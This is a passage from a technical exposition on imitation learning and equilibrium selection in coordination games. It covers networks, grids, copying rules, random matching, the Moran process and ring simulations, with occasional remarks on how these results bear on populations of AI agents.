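On an irregular network, each agent and its partners can be treated as one neighbourhood. The 2008 result requires agents throughout the network to see how others besides their own partners are doing, so that news of a success can pass from one neighbourhood to the next. This is the case, for example, on a connected network where everyone can see how their partners' partners are doing. The efficient convention, P, is then the only stochastically stable one if the network contains more non-overlapping neighbourhoods than the smallest neighbourhood has members, because P can spread to everyone from one small neighbourhood, while R has to enter all the separate neighbourhoods at once.

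This depends on the game being played in pairs. In other joint work, a single weak contribution spoils the result for everyone, as when a bug in one subroutine crashes a program. Economists call this a minimum-effort game, in which each agent earns the lowest effort among itself and its partners, minus a penalty for its own effort.

Suppose agents can choose an effort of 1 or 2, and each unit of effort reduces an agent's own payoff by 0.5. Everyone earns 1 if all choose 2, and 0.5 if all choose 1. When one agent slips from 2 to 1, its payoff falls to 0.5. Its partners' payoffs fall to 0, because their second unit of effort no longer earns them anything. If agents see only their partners, the agent that slipped sees no payoff higher than its own, so it never goes back to 2. Some partners may copy it, and later slips add more low-effort agents.

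Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer proved that, when agents see only those they play with, the lowest effort is the only stochastically stable convention in this game on every network. The result holds for both imitate the best and proportional imitation. The population also reaches this convention quickly by the standards of these models, because the decline never needs more than one error at a time. Using best response instead would not help the population escape, since an agent's best response is always to match the lowest effort among its neighbours.

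With wider sight, an agent near the slip can see others that still earn 1. The long-run outcome depends, as before, on how many non-overlapping neighbourhoods fit into the network and how many members the smallest neighbourhood has. The highest effort prevails if the first number is larger, and the lowest if the second is. In a network of nine agents where a hub is linked to the other eight, every neighbourhood contains the hub, so only one fits without overlap. The smallest has two members, so low effort prevails. If the hub is instead linked to four agents, each with one subordinate, every subordinate forms a neighbourhood of two with the agent above it. Four neighbourhoods then fit without overlap, and high effort prevails.

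A chain of AI agents whose final output is only as good as its worst step would be closer to this game than to the running example. Showing each agent only its immediate collaborators' scores would be a poor design for such a chain.

### Clusters on a grid

On a square grid where each agent plays and sees its eight neighbours, whether P spreads depends on the shape of the border between P-players and R-players. At a straight border, a P-player has five P partners and three R partners, so it scores 0.625. The R-player facing it sees another R-player behind it scoring 0.7, so it stays with R. The P-player sees a P-player behind it scoring 1, so it stays with P. At a diagonal border, an R-player touches, corner to corner, a P-player with seven P partners. That P-player scores 0.875, so the R-player copies it.

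A cluster of P surrounded by R therefore fills in its diagonal edges until its sides are straight, and then stops. A three-by-three square of P neither grows nor shrinks. A two-by-three rectangle of P disappears in one round, because no member scores above 0.625 and each can see an R-player that does. A rectangle of R surrounded by P has corners that touch well-placed P-players. It loses those corners, which exposes new ones, until the whole rectangle is gone.

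So on this grid the convention that surrounds the other has a great advantage, and the starting mixture matters even though agents imitate the best. Ille's general conditions are consistent with this. They imply that, with the running payoffs, the population settles on P if clusters of the two actions are about equally large after the first round, and on R if P survives only in a few clusters of six.

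P does much better in milder games. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, simulated 10,000 agents on grids and other networks, with random starting actions and a wide range of payoffs. Over much of the range where both conventions are stable, straight borders moved in P's favour under imitate the best. A two-by-three cluster on the eight-neighbour grid was then enough to take over the whole population. It made almost no difference whether a third, a half or two thirds of the agents started with the efficient action, because a large population with any of these mixtures contains a suitable cluster somewhere.

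The running example is harsher than those games. When payoffs are rescaled so that all-R gives 0 and all-P gives 1, a P-player that meets R gets −2.3 in the running example, while the lowest value in the simulations is about −1. Before rescaling, the difference is small. If all-R gave 0.6 instead of 0.7, a straight border would advance, because the 0.625 earned by P-players on the border would exceed the payoff of every R-player in view. A modest error in measuring the payoffs could therefore change the prediction from P taking over to P staying confined to a few rectangles.

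Results also do not carry over from one grid to another. If agents play and see only the four agents directly beside, above and below them, a P-player on a straight border has three P partners out of four, so it scores 0.75 and P advances. Diagonal borders do not move on this grid, because the P-players on them score only 0.5. A three-by-three square of P-players therefore grows into a diamond of 13 agents and then stops.

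### Shared partners and hubs

Roca and colleagues also identified two features of a network that affect the outcome. One is clustering, which means that an agent's partners tend to be partners of each other. Clustering consistently helped the efficient convention, under both imitate the best and proportional imitation. Grids with six or eight neighbours have many triangles of agents who are all partners, and efficient coordination did better there than on random networks with the same number of links. The four-neighbour grid has no triangles, and its results hardly differed from those of a random network.

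This is probably because of the scores at the border. On the eight-neighbour grid, a P-player at a straight border has five P partners. In a random network where partners seldom have partners in common, an agent at the edge of a small P group may have just one P partner out of eight and score 0.125, which is too low for any R-player to copy.

Much of the problem disappears when agents can see beyond their partners, because an R-player can then see past the struggling agents at the edge to a successful one inside. In *Imitation and Efficient Contagion*, Boyer and Jonard (2010) modelled whom agents play with separately from whom they see. They found that the efficient action tends to spread more easily when neighbourhoods grow quickly with distance, provided agents behave conservatively. Clustering may therefore be less of an advantage when agents can see further, since overlap between agents'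 sets of partners slows that growth.

The other feature is how unequally links are spread over the agents. Roca and colleagues compared networks averaging eight links per agent, from those where every agent had exactly eight to those with a few very large hubs. When agents copied their best neighbour, the efficient convention did worse as the inequality grew.

Agents in these simulations compared total payoffs, so a hub's score reflected how many partners it had, which limits what the results mean for a real system. With the payoffs used throughout, an R-player with 50 R partners would earn 35 in total and a P-player with eight P partners would earn 8, so everyone who saw both would copy R. If they compared averages instead, the scores would be 0.7 and 1, and they would all copy P. A leaderboard that ranks agents by tasks completed works like the total, and one that ranks them by success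 rate works like the average.

Hubs can also help the better convention under some payoffs. *Evolutionary network games* (Cimini, 2017) analyses a coordination game in which cooperating has a fixed cost and brings a gain for every cooperating partner. A hub recovers the cost easily because it has many partners, and on very large networks with extreme hubs, some cooperation survived however small the gain per partner. This result does not apply to the running example, because P has no fixed cost there.

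### Gentler copying rules

One common form of proportional imitation can move the border the other way, though it sounds like a mild variant of imitate the best. Each agent picks one visible agent at random and, if that agent scored higher, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in their scores.

In the ring where agents play neighbours one place away and see up to two places away, the R-player at the border scores 0.6. One of the four agents it sees is a P-player scoring 1, so its chance of switching is proportional to ¼ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.1. The P-player at the border scores 0.5 and sees R-players scoring 0.6 and 0.7, so its chance of switching is proportional to ¼ × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.075. If agents revise one at a time, P gains an agent at the border about four times for every three times it loses one.

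That favours P, but a small block may die out before it can spread. On a long ring, a block of three P-players survives and spreads only about one time in four, whereas under imitate the best it always did. A block of ten survives and spreads about nine times in ten.

The same calculation for other distances, and for the rule of copying the action with the best average score, gives:

| Plays | Sees | Copy the single best | Copy the best average | Proportional imitation |
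|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | frozen | frozen | R advances |
| 1 | 2 | P advances | P advances | P advances on balance |
| 2 | 1 | frozen | frozen | R advances |
| 2 | 2 | P advances | frozen | R advances on balance |

The rules differ most in the bottom row. An agent that copies the single best is drawn to the one P-player with 0.75. Averaging dilutes that score with the border P's 0.5, and the R-players in view then look better. Under proportional imitation, the gap between 0.75 and the border R's 0.6 is too small to make up for the border P's more frequent defections. (For the averaging rule with immediate neighbours only, Chen, Chow and Wu (2013), in *Imitation, local interaction, and coordination*, derived conditions under which players of both actions coexist in the long run.)

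Imitate the best favours P because agents copy the neighbour with the highest payoff, and P's highest payoff is greater than R's. Rules that also give weight to ordinary P-players are affected by P's low payoffs at the border, so the outcome of proportional imitation depends more on the starting mixture. In a large population where everyone plays everyone, proportional imitation leads to P only if more than 58% start with P. Cimini likewise found that the outcome of proportional imitation in a coordination game depends on the initial share of cooperators.

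On the eight-neighbour grid, Roca and colleagues found that clustering widened the range of games in which proportional imitation reached the efficient convention. But the boundary of that range depended on the starting share, which it did not under imitate the best. Proportional imitation was also much slower. Adding caution to a copying rule may therefore protect agents from copying neighbours who were just lucky, but also remove the mechanism that lets a small group of P-players convert the rest.

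### What people did on circles and grids

Laboratory experiments give only limited support to any of these predictions. In *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser gave people the same instructions and the same number of neighbours but placed some on a circle and others on a grid. Those on the grid coordinated less on the payoff-dominant action.

Copying could explain this. With the running payoffs and four neighbours each, a block of P on a ring keeps advancing once it has four members, while on a grid it grows into a diamond and stops. But copying does not explain why neighbourhood size on the circle made no difference in the long run. Under imitate the best, size should matter, because P freezes with two neighbours and advances with four. The experiments varied who played with whom, not how people learned, so they cannot show whether the subjects were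 copying, responding to their neighbours or doing some of each.

### Playing with anyone, seeing only a few

In many systems, agents do not have fixed partners. A dispatcher may assign each task to whichever agent is free, while each agent still sees the results of only a few others. Khan (2013) studied this arrangement in *Coordination under global random interaction and local imitation*. In each round, every agent plays one game with a partner drawn at random from the whole population. Each agent then copies whichever agent scored highest among itself and its neighbours on a fixed network.

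A P-player in the middle of a group of P-players may still meet an R-player, so there is no border in the earlier sense, and P spreads by luck. If two agents in an all-R population try P by mistake and happen to meet, both score 1. Their neighbours copy them, and with further lucky pairings P can pass through the whole network, so two errors are enough whatever the size of the population. Khan proved that all-P is stochastically stable for any connected network of at least six agents.

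All-R may be stochastically stable too. Suppose ten agents in a line all play P, and each sees only the agents next to it. Agents 2 and 3 switch to R by mistake and are randomly paired with agents 1 and 4. In the running example, the two R-players score 0.5 and their partners score 0. Agent 1 sees only agent 2, so it copies R. Agent 4 also sees agent 5, which scored 1, so it keeps P. There are now three R-players, and a run of unlucky pairings can spread R down the line one agent at a time. Two errors are therefore enough for R to take over from P, the same number P needs to take over from R.

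Khan gave two conditions that each rule this out and leave all-P as the only stochastically stable state. One is that all agents see the same number of others. The other is that every agent sees at least four others. After two errors, at most four agents have a bad round or play R, so everyone can still see a P-player with a perfect score. Four is close to the minimum. Khan constructed a twelve-agent network in which eight agents see four others and four see only three, and two errors could again tip it from P to R.

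However, the favourable pairings may take a long time to occur. Khan's results also depend on each score coming from a single game, since averaging over more games would dilute the effect of one lucky meeting between two P-players.

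## Choosing how many games are played between copies

Luck in single-game scores lets P spread in Khan's model, but it does not always help the efficient convention. Its effect depends on the copying rule, and similar-looking models have produced opposite results.

### Playing everyone, or playing once

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) assumes that agents revise their actions based on their average payoff against the whole population, as if each had played every other agent. The action with the higher average then gains players, and occasionally an agent changes its action at random. The rule doesn't specify how fast the better action spreads or why agents switch to it, so it covers both copying and gradual best response. As the random changes become very rare, the population spends almost all of its time in the risk-dominant convention.

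In the running example with 100 agents, leaving all-R takes 59 errors and leaving all-P takes 42, the same as under best response.

*Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) changed how agents earn their scores. All agents pair up at random, each plays one game, and the action that earned more on average in those games spreads. The efficient convention then wins in the long run, whether or not it is risk-dominant.

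Suppose two agents in an all-R population try P by mistake. Usually both meet R-players, score 0 and go back to R. But one time in 99 they meet each other and both score 1, while the other 98 agents score 0.7. P then has the higher average, so if everyone revises at once, the whole population switches to P.

R has no comparable shortcut. In a population of P-players, R does best when every R-player meets a P-player, which gives the R-player 0.5 and the P-player 0. With 33 R-players, 34 of the 67 P-players still meet each other, so P averages 34/67, or 0.507, just above R's 0.5. With 34 R-players, P's average falls to 32/66, or 0.485, which is below R's. Leaving all-P therefore takes 34 errors.

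Copying the single highest score makes P safer still, because even one pair of P-players who meet will score 1, which no R-player can match. If everyone sees everyone, R can win only when no two P-players meet, which requires at least 50 R-players.

| Games behind each score | Agents copy | Errors to leave all-R | Errors to leave all-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with every other agent | the better average | 59 | 42 |
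| One with a random partner | the better average | 2 | 34 |
| One with a random partner | the best single score | 2 | 50 |

(When everyone plays everyone, all players of an action earn the same, so the first row holds for both copying rules.)

The population also no longer takes impossibly long to leave all-R. If all agents revise after every round and err 1% of the time, P takes over about once in 530 rounds when they copy the better average, and about once in 200 when they copy the best single score. P then stays, because leaving it would take 34 simultaneous errors, which practically never happen. In this setting, copying as often as possible lets the population leave the inferior convention.

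### A few more games undo most of the effect

Robson and Vega-Redondo's result holds for any finite number of games between revisions, with new random partners each time. *Random matching in adaptive dynamics* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2009) explains why it is misleading to conclude from this that a thousand games per copy are as good as one.

However many games are played between copies, two P-players could happen to meet each other in all of them. If the number of games is fixed and errors become ever rarer, this coincidence eventually becomes more likely than the dozens of errors P would otherwise need, and P wins. But a real population has some fixed error rate. Ellison and colleagues proved that at a fixed error rate, for almost all payoffs, long-run behaviour approaches that of the model in which everyone plays everyone as the number of games grows. That model favours R in the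 running example.

The table shows how soon this happens in the running example, assuming 100 agents that copy the better average, all revise at once and err 1% of the time.

| Games per copy | Chance that two P-players among 98 R-players look better | Average wait to leave all-R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 99 | about 530 rounds of copying |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | about 50,000 rounds |
| 10 | 1 in 800 billion | about 4 trillion rounds |

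With ten games per copy, the two P-players have to meet at least seven times for the population to escape. This still takes only two errors, but it is so unlikely that nobody will see it happen. In a population of this size, the escape that Robson and Vega-Redondo found is therefore realistic only with one or two games per copy. Reducing the number from a thousand to a hundred is unlikely to help.

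### Population size and the number revising at once

P's advantage can disappear even with one game per copy. In *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players*, Miękisz studied the rule of copying the better average and found that the result depends on the number of agents, the error rate and how many agents revise together.

Very small populations can favour R. When one R-player enters a population of P-players, its partner loses a full point, which lowers P's average by 1/(*n* − 1) in a population of *n* agents. If R earns almost as much as P against a P-player, this loss is enough for the R-player to score higher than the P-players' average. Miękisz's condition for the running payoffs is *n* < 3, so the exception does not matter there. But R could earn 0.99 against P instead of 0.5, for example if R were an old message format that nearly every new agent could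 still read. The condition would then be *n* < 101. In a population of 100, a single R-player would score 0.99 while the 99 P-players averaged 0.9899. One error would be enough to leave all-P, but leaving all-R would still take two, so R would be the stochastically stable convention.

The number of agents revising at once matters more in larger populations. Miękisz proved that if everyone revises in every round, P prevails both when errors are rare enough and when the population is large enough. If one agent revises at a time, P still prevails as the error rate approaches zero, but at any fixed low error rate, a large enough population mostly plays R.

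In the second case, a lucky meeting of two P-players converts only one other agent before agents are randomly paired again, so P has to win many comparisons in a row to spread. In a large population, each action's average payoff is close to its expected value, so P loses nearly every comparison until about 58% of agents play it.

In the running example, when there are three P-players, at most two can meet each other, so P averages at most 0.667, less than R's 0.698. A third error is therefore needed to add a fourth P-player. With 100 agents revising one at a time, the population spends more time in all-R than in all-P unless agents err in fewer than about three revisions in a million. At an error rate of 1%, leaving either convention would take longer than any real system runs, so the population keeps whichever one it starts near.

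Miękisz extended the result for large populations to agents that revise independently in each round, but only if they revise very rarely. With 100 agents and 1% errors, each agent would have to revise less than once in 100 million rounds. The theorems do not cover most real systems, which lie between this extreme and everyone revising at once.

The results above are for agents that compare average scores. Copying the best single score works much better when agents revise one at a time, provided that they see the whole population. One pair of P-players is then enough to make the next agent that revises choose P, however many other P-players did badly. Once about three agents play P, the action gains players more often than it loses them, and this threshold hardly depends on population size. If 100 agents with a 1% error rate all start with R, they need about 1,100 revisions, or 11 each, before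 half of them play P. Under the averaging rule, the same population would practically never reach that point.

Population size alone does not predict the outcome. *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players*, a short review, describes populations that change their favoured convention several times as they grow. *Large Population Limits for Evolutionary Dynamics with Random Matching* (2012) found a class of games in which randomly matched populations do not approach the behaviour of the average-payoff model, even as their size tends to infinity.

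### Copying in proportion to payoff

Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2006), in *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, reached the opposite conclusion about frequent copying. They used a version of the Moran process, a model from population genetics in which successful individuals leave more offspring. For learning agents, leaving offspring means that another agent adopts one's action. One cycle runs as follows:

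1. Chance draws two agents from the population to play one game. This happens *s* times, with a new draw each time.
2. Chance picks one agent to copy. Each agent's probability is proportional to its total payoff from those games.
3. The copy replaces a randomly chosen agent.
4. All payoffs return to zero.

With *s* = 1, only two agents have any payoff when copying takes place. If both play the same action, the process copies a player of that action, however much the game paid. The sizes of the payoffs matter only when a P-player has met an R-player. The outcome therefore doesn't depend on what each action earns against itself, which is what makes one convention better than the other.

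In the running example, when a P-player meets an R-player, the P-player gets 0 and the R-player gets 0.5, so the process always copies the R-player. In a population of 10 R-players and 90 P-players, the R-players would take over more than 99.9% of the time.

Roca and colleagues illustrated the effect with a Stag Hunt, a type of coordination game. The efficient action earned 1 against itself and 0.01 against the inefficient action, which earned 0.2 against itself and 0.8 against the efficient one. In a population of 100 with many games between copies (large *s*), either action could take over, depending on whether the efficient one's starting share was above or below about 49%. With fewer games between copies, the efficient action needed a larger starting share. With a single game, the inefficient action was the only attractor, so the population ended there from almost any starting share.

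The efficient action in this example is also the risk-dominant one, since it earns 0.505 against a partner equally likely to choose either action, compared with 0.500 for the inefficient action. The result therefore favours whichever action earns more when the two partners choose differently, rather than strengthening the usual pull towards safety.

Their Harmony game shows the same effect more clearly. Action A earns more than action B whatever the partner does, so no agent has a reason to choose B. Against a partner playing A, A earns 1 and B earns 0.75. Against a partner playing B, A earns 0.25 and B earns 0.01. But when an agent playing A meets one playing B, the B player earns 0.75 and the A player 0.25, and with very fast selection B took over from almost any starting point. With about ten games per copy, A almost always won.

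### Putting the two results on one scale

In Roca and colleagues' model, *s* counts games in the whole population, not games per agent. Each game involves two agents, so in a population of 100, *s* = 1 means that each agent's score is based on an average of 0.02 games (0.02 games per copy). Their *s* = 100 means 2 games per copy. Robson and Vega-Redondo's single round of matching, in which every agent plays once, corresponds to *s* = 50.

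For the running example, the Moran process in a large population gives these thresholds:

| Games in the whole population between copies | Games per copy with 100 agents | P tends to grow if its share is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | no share is enough |
| 2 | 0.04 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 63% |
| 100 | 2 | 59% |
| unlimited | unlimited | 58% |

Copying does most of its harm when the great majority of agents have not yet played. Once agents have played one game each, the threshold is close to its slow-selection value.

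Larger populations need even fewer games per agent. In their later review, Roca and colleagues ran the Stag Hunt with 1,000 agents, and 100 games between copies, or 0.2 per agent, were enough to produce the slow-selection result. The process depends on the total earnings of each action, and 100 games give about equally good estimates of the balance between those totals in populations of any size.

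The difference in scale explains only part of the disagreement, because the copying rules also differ. Suppose that 100 agents each play one game, and that the only two P-players meet. Under Robson and Vega-Redondo's rule, P's average of 1 is higher than R's 0.7, so everyone may switch to P. In the Moran process, agents are copied in proportion to their points, and each copy replaces at most one agent. The two P-players have earned 2 of the population's 70.6 points, so the chance that one of them is copied is 2.8%, barely above their 2% share of the population. A lucky meeting therefore helps P only slightly. Ellison and colleagues also found that the Moran process's results do not depend on whether errors vanish before or after the number of games grows. With many games per copy, the process behaves much like the model in which everyone plays everyone, even when errors are very rare.

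Copying the best gives no protection when there is less than one game per agent. Suppose only one game is played before the whole population copies the best score, and agents who did not play have no score. In an all-P population with one R-player, there is a 1 in 50 chance that the R-player is in the game. If so, the R-player scores 0.5, its partner scores 0, and everyone copies R. In an all-R population with two P-players, everyone copies P only if those two play each other, which has a 1 in 4,950 chance. Leaving all-P takes one error and leaving all-R takes two, so R has the advantage.

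For agents that copy the best score they can see, the effect of copying more often reverses when copying becomes very frequent. Going from ten games per copy to one gives the population a way to leave R. Going well below one game per copy, so that agents copy when hardly any of them have a recent result, gives it an easier way to leave P. An operator can avoid the second problem by letting agents copy only after every agent they can see has played at least once.

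Agents may also have reasons other than the game to copy each other. Roca and colleagues added a fixed background payoff to every agent, as if each also earned from unrelated work. When this payoff was a tenth of what agents earned from the game, the results hardly changed. When it was about equal to the game's earnings, fast selection still raised the share of agents that had to play the efficient action for it to spread, but by less. When it was ten or more times larger, copying became almost random at every selection speed.

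### When the top score is only luck

A population can move away from R when two P-players happen to meet. This luck is useful because P still scores 1 if everybody copies it. A single score cannot show whether a success will last in this way.

Suppose that an agent with a steady payoff of 0.7 can see ten others, whose policy pays 1 in a tenth of games and otherwise 0. The policy is worth 0.1 a game. After one game each, the chance that at least one of the ten shows a 1 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. An agent that copies the best would then give up a payoff seven times as large. More games per copy make this mistake less likely:

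| Games per copy | Ten gamblers in view | A hundred gamblers in view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 4 in a million | 37 in a million |

Seeing more agents makes the problem worse, since the best of a hundred lucky draws is better than the best of ten. This is a drawback of the wide visibility that helped P on the ring. A few more games per copy can make up for it here, but the number needed depends on how the policy's payoffs are spread. If it earned 10 once in a hundred games, its average would still be 0.1. But after ten games, a single win would raise an agent's average to at least 1, and the chance that at least one of ten gamblers averages more than 0.7 would be 63%. With a hundred games per copy, that chance would fall below 1 in 10,000.

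The gamble can also trap a population. If 100 agents all gamble and see each other's latest score, an agent that tries the steady policy has the top score only if none of the other 99 wins, which happens about three times in 100,000. The population stays at an average of 0.1, even though any agent would gain by switching alone, without coordinating with the others. More frequent copying directly causes this kind of lock-in. An established P population is safer in the running example because its members score 1 in every game, which gamblers can only tie.

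In simulations by Roca and colleagues, a thousand agents played the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Each agent had a minimum share that it would accept, and offered the same share to others. After every *s* games, a copy of the richest agent replaced the poorest. On average, two copies in three had a minimum one unit higher or lower than the original's. When *s* was small, the population's average minimum kept fluctuating throughout the simulation. When *s* was large enough for each agent to play many games between copies, the average changed smoothly. Agents kept their earnings after each copy, so luck from before the last copy could also affect who was copied next.

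### A copying rule that allows for luck

Another remedy, besides playing more games, is to change the copying rule. Schlag (1994), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, asked which rule an agent should use if it knows almost nothing about the game. Each agent plays a random partner and then sees the action and latest payoff of one other agent. Schlag looked for rules that never lower an agent's expected payoff in the next round, whatever the payoffs and whatever the others are playing. This expected payoff is calculated assuming that the others keep their current actions and that the agent is equally likely to be in any position in the population.

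Copying the other agent whenever it scored higher fails this test. If 55% of partners play P in the running example, P scores 0.55 on average and R scores 0.59. But in a single game, a P-player scores either 1, which is more than any R-player scores, or 0, which is less. An R-player that looks at a P-player therefore switches 55% of the time, while a P-player that looks at an R-player switches only 45% of the time. On balance, agents move to P, even though R currently has the higher average score.

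Proportional imitation corrects this by counting how much better the other agent did:

- An R-player's chance of switching is proportional to 0.55 × (0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.3), or 0.2255.
- A P-player's chance of switching is proportional to 0.45 × (0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.7), or 0.2655.

The difference, 0.04, equals the difference between the two expected payoffs. The average amount by which R beats P, minus the average amount by which P beats R, always equals R's expected payoff minus P's. One lucky score can still mislead an individual, but the population as a whole moves towards the action with the higher expected payoff, even when each score comes from one game.

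Schlag proved that no rule meeting the condition gives a higher expected improvement than the best version of proportional imitation. Another rule does equally well without requiring agents to see each other's payoffs. Under this rule, an agent copies the action of whichever agent it happens to see, with a probability proportional to how far its own payoff falls short of the maximum possible. This could suit a system in which agents publish their actions but not their payoffs.

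In a coordination game, protecting agents against copying a lucky score makes the efficient convention, P, harder to reach. With single-game scores, copying whoever did better leads the population to P if about half of it starts there, while proportional imitation needs 58%. A population that starts at 55% P therefore reaches P under the first rule but goes back to R under the second. Schlag's agents, who use proportional imitation, improve their payoff given what the others are doing now, and best-responding agents stay in all-R for the same reason.

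The number of games between copies therefore matters less under proportional imitation than under the other rules. Playing more games reduces random fluctuations but does not change which action tends to become more common, so changing the copying interval is unlikely to get agents that use this rule out of an inferior convention.

### How quickly agents learn the payoffs

Agents may also differ in how fast they learn about the game itself. *Inertial Coordination Games* (Koh, Li and Uzui, 2025) studies this speed. Each agent receives private information about how good a risky action is and, instead of imitating others, chooses a best response to what it believes they did in the previous period.

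In one of their examples, a safe action pays 1, and a risky action pays 0.4 plus the share of agents who took it in the previous period. The risky action therefore pays 0.9 if half the agents took it, which makes the safe action risk-dominant, but 1.4 if they all did. Suppose a shock makes 75% of agents start with the risky action. The population returns to the safe action if agents learn slowly about the 0.4, but can stay with the risky one if they learn fast.

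If the precision of agents' beliefs (one divided by the variance) grows more slowly than the square of time, the population ends at the risk-dominant action wherever it started. This is the case when agents receive one equally informative signal per period. If precision grows faster than the square of time, the outcome can depend on where the population started. For example, agents that pool all their information with a random partner each period double their precision every time, which is fast enough.

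Fast learners soon become confident about the payoffs and about what everyone else is doing, so they settle into the current convention before doubts can spread. Slow learners stay unsure about each other, which gradually pushes them towards the action that is best against an evenly divided population. Early information matters more because early choices influence all later ones.

In the example, fast learning preserves a good start, but it does not inherently favour the efficient convention. If the 0.4 is changed to 0.6 and only 25% of agents start with the risky action, that action is both risk-dominant and efficient, but it is worth only 0.85 at the start. Agents who know the payoffs from the beginning all choose the safe action and stay with it, although each would earn 1.6 if they all took the risk. So agents that share accurate information quickly can keep an inferior convention that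 less informed agents would have left.

Evidence on how often people revise their actions must be read alongside evidence on whether they copy at all. Koh and colleagues cite an experiment by Mäs and Nax (2016), in which 96% of choices in coordination games were best responses to the previous round. If people mostly choose this way rather than by copying, the results for single-game copying may have little relevance to them. A direct test would have to show subjects each other's scores, keep the game and the matching the same, and vary only the number of games they play before they may change their action.

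## Simulating the population and choosing how many agents copy at once

Real populations seldom meet the conditions of a theorem, because the network is irregular, agents see only some scores, and errors are too common to treat as vanishingly rare. The practical alternative is to program the agents' rule and watch what the population does. A good model is the study by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues that supplied the payoffs of the running example. They put 20 to 60 agents on a ring and ran each simulation for 200,000 rounds.

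### One round, step by step

Each agent has up to *k* possible partners on either side and sees *m* agents on either side. A round runs as follows:

1. Play. Each pair of possible partners meets with probability *p*, and each agent uses the same action against everyone it meets.
2. Score. An agent's score is its average payoff per game in this round.
3. Observe. Each agent sees the actions and scores of the agents within its range, and its own.
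4. Copy. Each agent that has the opportunity to revise takes the action of the highest scorer it sees. A tie rule decides what happens if P and R share the top score.
5. Err. With a small probability, an agent picks one of the two actions at random instead.

The next round starts with fresh scores.

Three details are easy to get wrong in the code. First, if all agents copy at once, the program must compute every new action from the old ones before changing any of them. If it overwrites actions as it moves along the ring, the agents copy one after another in a fixed order, which is a different model. Second, half the time, an agent that errs in step 5 picks the action it would have played anyway, so an error rate of 10% here corresponds to 5% in the earlier calculations, where an error always meant the wrong action. Third, the programmer has to decide what score to give an agent that met nobody.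 With two possible partners and *p* = 0.5, an average of a quarter of the agents meet nobody in each round.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues varied seven settings: the number of agents, both distances, the probability of meeting, the tie rule, inertia and the error rate. Even a coarse grid of all the combinations would have taken about 193 million runs, so they drew the settings at random for each of about 1.12 million runs. Error rates lay between 1% and 10%. In half the runs, all possible partners met in every round, and in the rest, some meetings did not take place. Every agent started with P or R with equal probability.

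Their measure of success is the time a population spends at all-P, divided by the time it spends at either all-P or all-R. If a run spends 30% of its rounds at all-P, 10% at all-R and 60% in mixtures, it scores 75%. The measure excludes mixtures, which can take up nearly all of a noisy run. With 60 agents and a 10% error rate, all agents play the same action in fewer than 5% of rounds.

### What the runs found

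The table gives the average of this measure under different conditions. "Relatively large" means that the ring has more than (2*k* + 1)² agents, as the theory requires when agents see further than they play.

| | All possible partners meet | Some meetings skipped | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents see further than they play | 63.9% | 85.5% | 74.7% |
| They do not | 26.4% | 51.7% | 39.0% |
| Ring relatively large | 93.0% | 94.4% | 93.6% |
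| Ring not relatively large | 38.1% | 64.6% | 51.3% |
| Sees further, and ring relatively large | 98.3% | 100% | 99.2% |
| At least one of these missing | 38.1% | 64.3% | 51.1% |

When both conditions held, populations behaved almost exactly as the theorem predicts, even though errors were far from rare. Wide sight alone was much less reliable. Once agents saw further than they played, extending their sight more did not help.

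Because the populations had at most 60 agents, a ring could count as relatively large only if agents played no more than three neighbours on either side, and only 11% of the runs qualified. The 93.6% therefore reflects small neighbourhoods at least as much as large populations. Most runs had much larger neighbourhoods, and on average an agent's possible partners made up about half the population. The overall averages depend on this mix of settings, so they don't give the chance that a particular system will end up at P.

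Skipping some meetings helped P in every row, and larger interaction neighbourhoods hurt it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues summarise both results as "more interactions" leading to less efficiency. To see how skipped meetings can help, suppose agents play with and observe only their immediate neighbours. If all partners meet, the border between a long block of P and a long block of R does not move. Suppose instead that each pair meets with probability one half, that agents who met nobody have no score, and that ties change nothing.

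- The R-player at the border switches if the P-player next to it met its P partner but not its R partner, because that P-player then scores 1. This happens in 4 rounds out of 16.
- The P-player at the border switches if the P-player behind it met nobody and the R-player in front met somebody. This happens in 3 rounds out of 16.

P therefore gains ground on balance, through the same kind of lucky scores that can help it when agents play fewer games per copy.

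Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *Imitation, network size, and efficiency*, ran more than 100,000 further simulations on rings to test the earlier theorem for agents who observe exactly the neighbours they play with. The efficient convention also prevailed in many settings that violated the theorem's size condition, and its share declined gradually as settings moved further from that condition. An operator whose population is slightly too small for the theorem therefore has no reason to expect a sudden drop in that share.

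### How much the starting point still mattered

Because the starting actions were random, some runs began with a few more P-players and others with a few more R-players. Runs with an initial P majority spent 74.0% of their uniform time at all-P, compared with 37.1% for runs with an initial R majority. The long-run balance between the conventions doesn't depend on the starting majority, so this difference shows that 200,000 rounds were too few to reveal it.

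The run length was based on a calculation that after 200,000 rounds, one more round changes the measured shares of time by less than 1 part in 100,000. This is true of any process, even one that never leaves its first convention, because a single round has so little weight by then. So it is not evidence that the population has had time to move between conventions, and some of the populations could not have done so. If 40 agents all play each other, P outscores R only when at least 24 of them play P. If all 40 start with R, the chance that 24 play P by mistake in the same round is below 1 in 10²⁰, even at the highest error rate in the study.

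Alós-Ferrer and colleagues checked how much this mattered by repeating every run without errors. About 55% of the starting states led to all-P, after 261 rounds on average, and 45% led to all-R, after 474. When they controlled for these outcomes, larger interaction neighbourhoods and more frequent meetings still hurt P, and wider sight still helped it. The benefit of having more agents disappeared, except where agents saw further than they played. Elsewhere, larger rings seem to have done better mainly because a random start was more likely to lead to P, which doesn't help an operator whose agents all begin with R.

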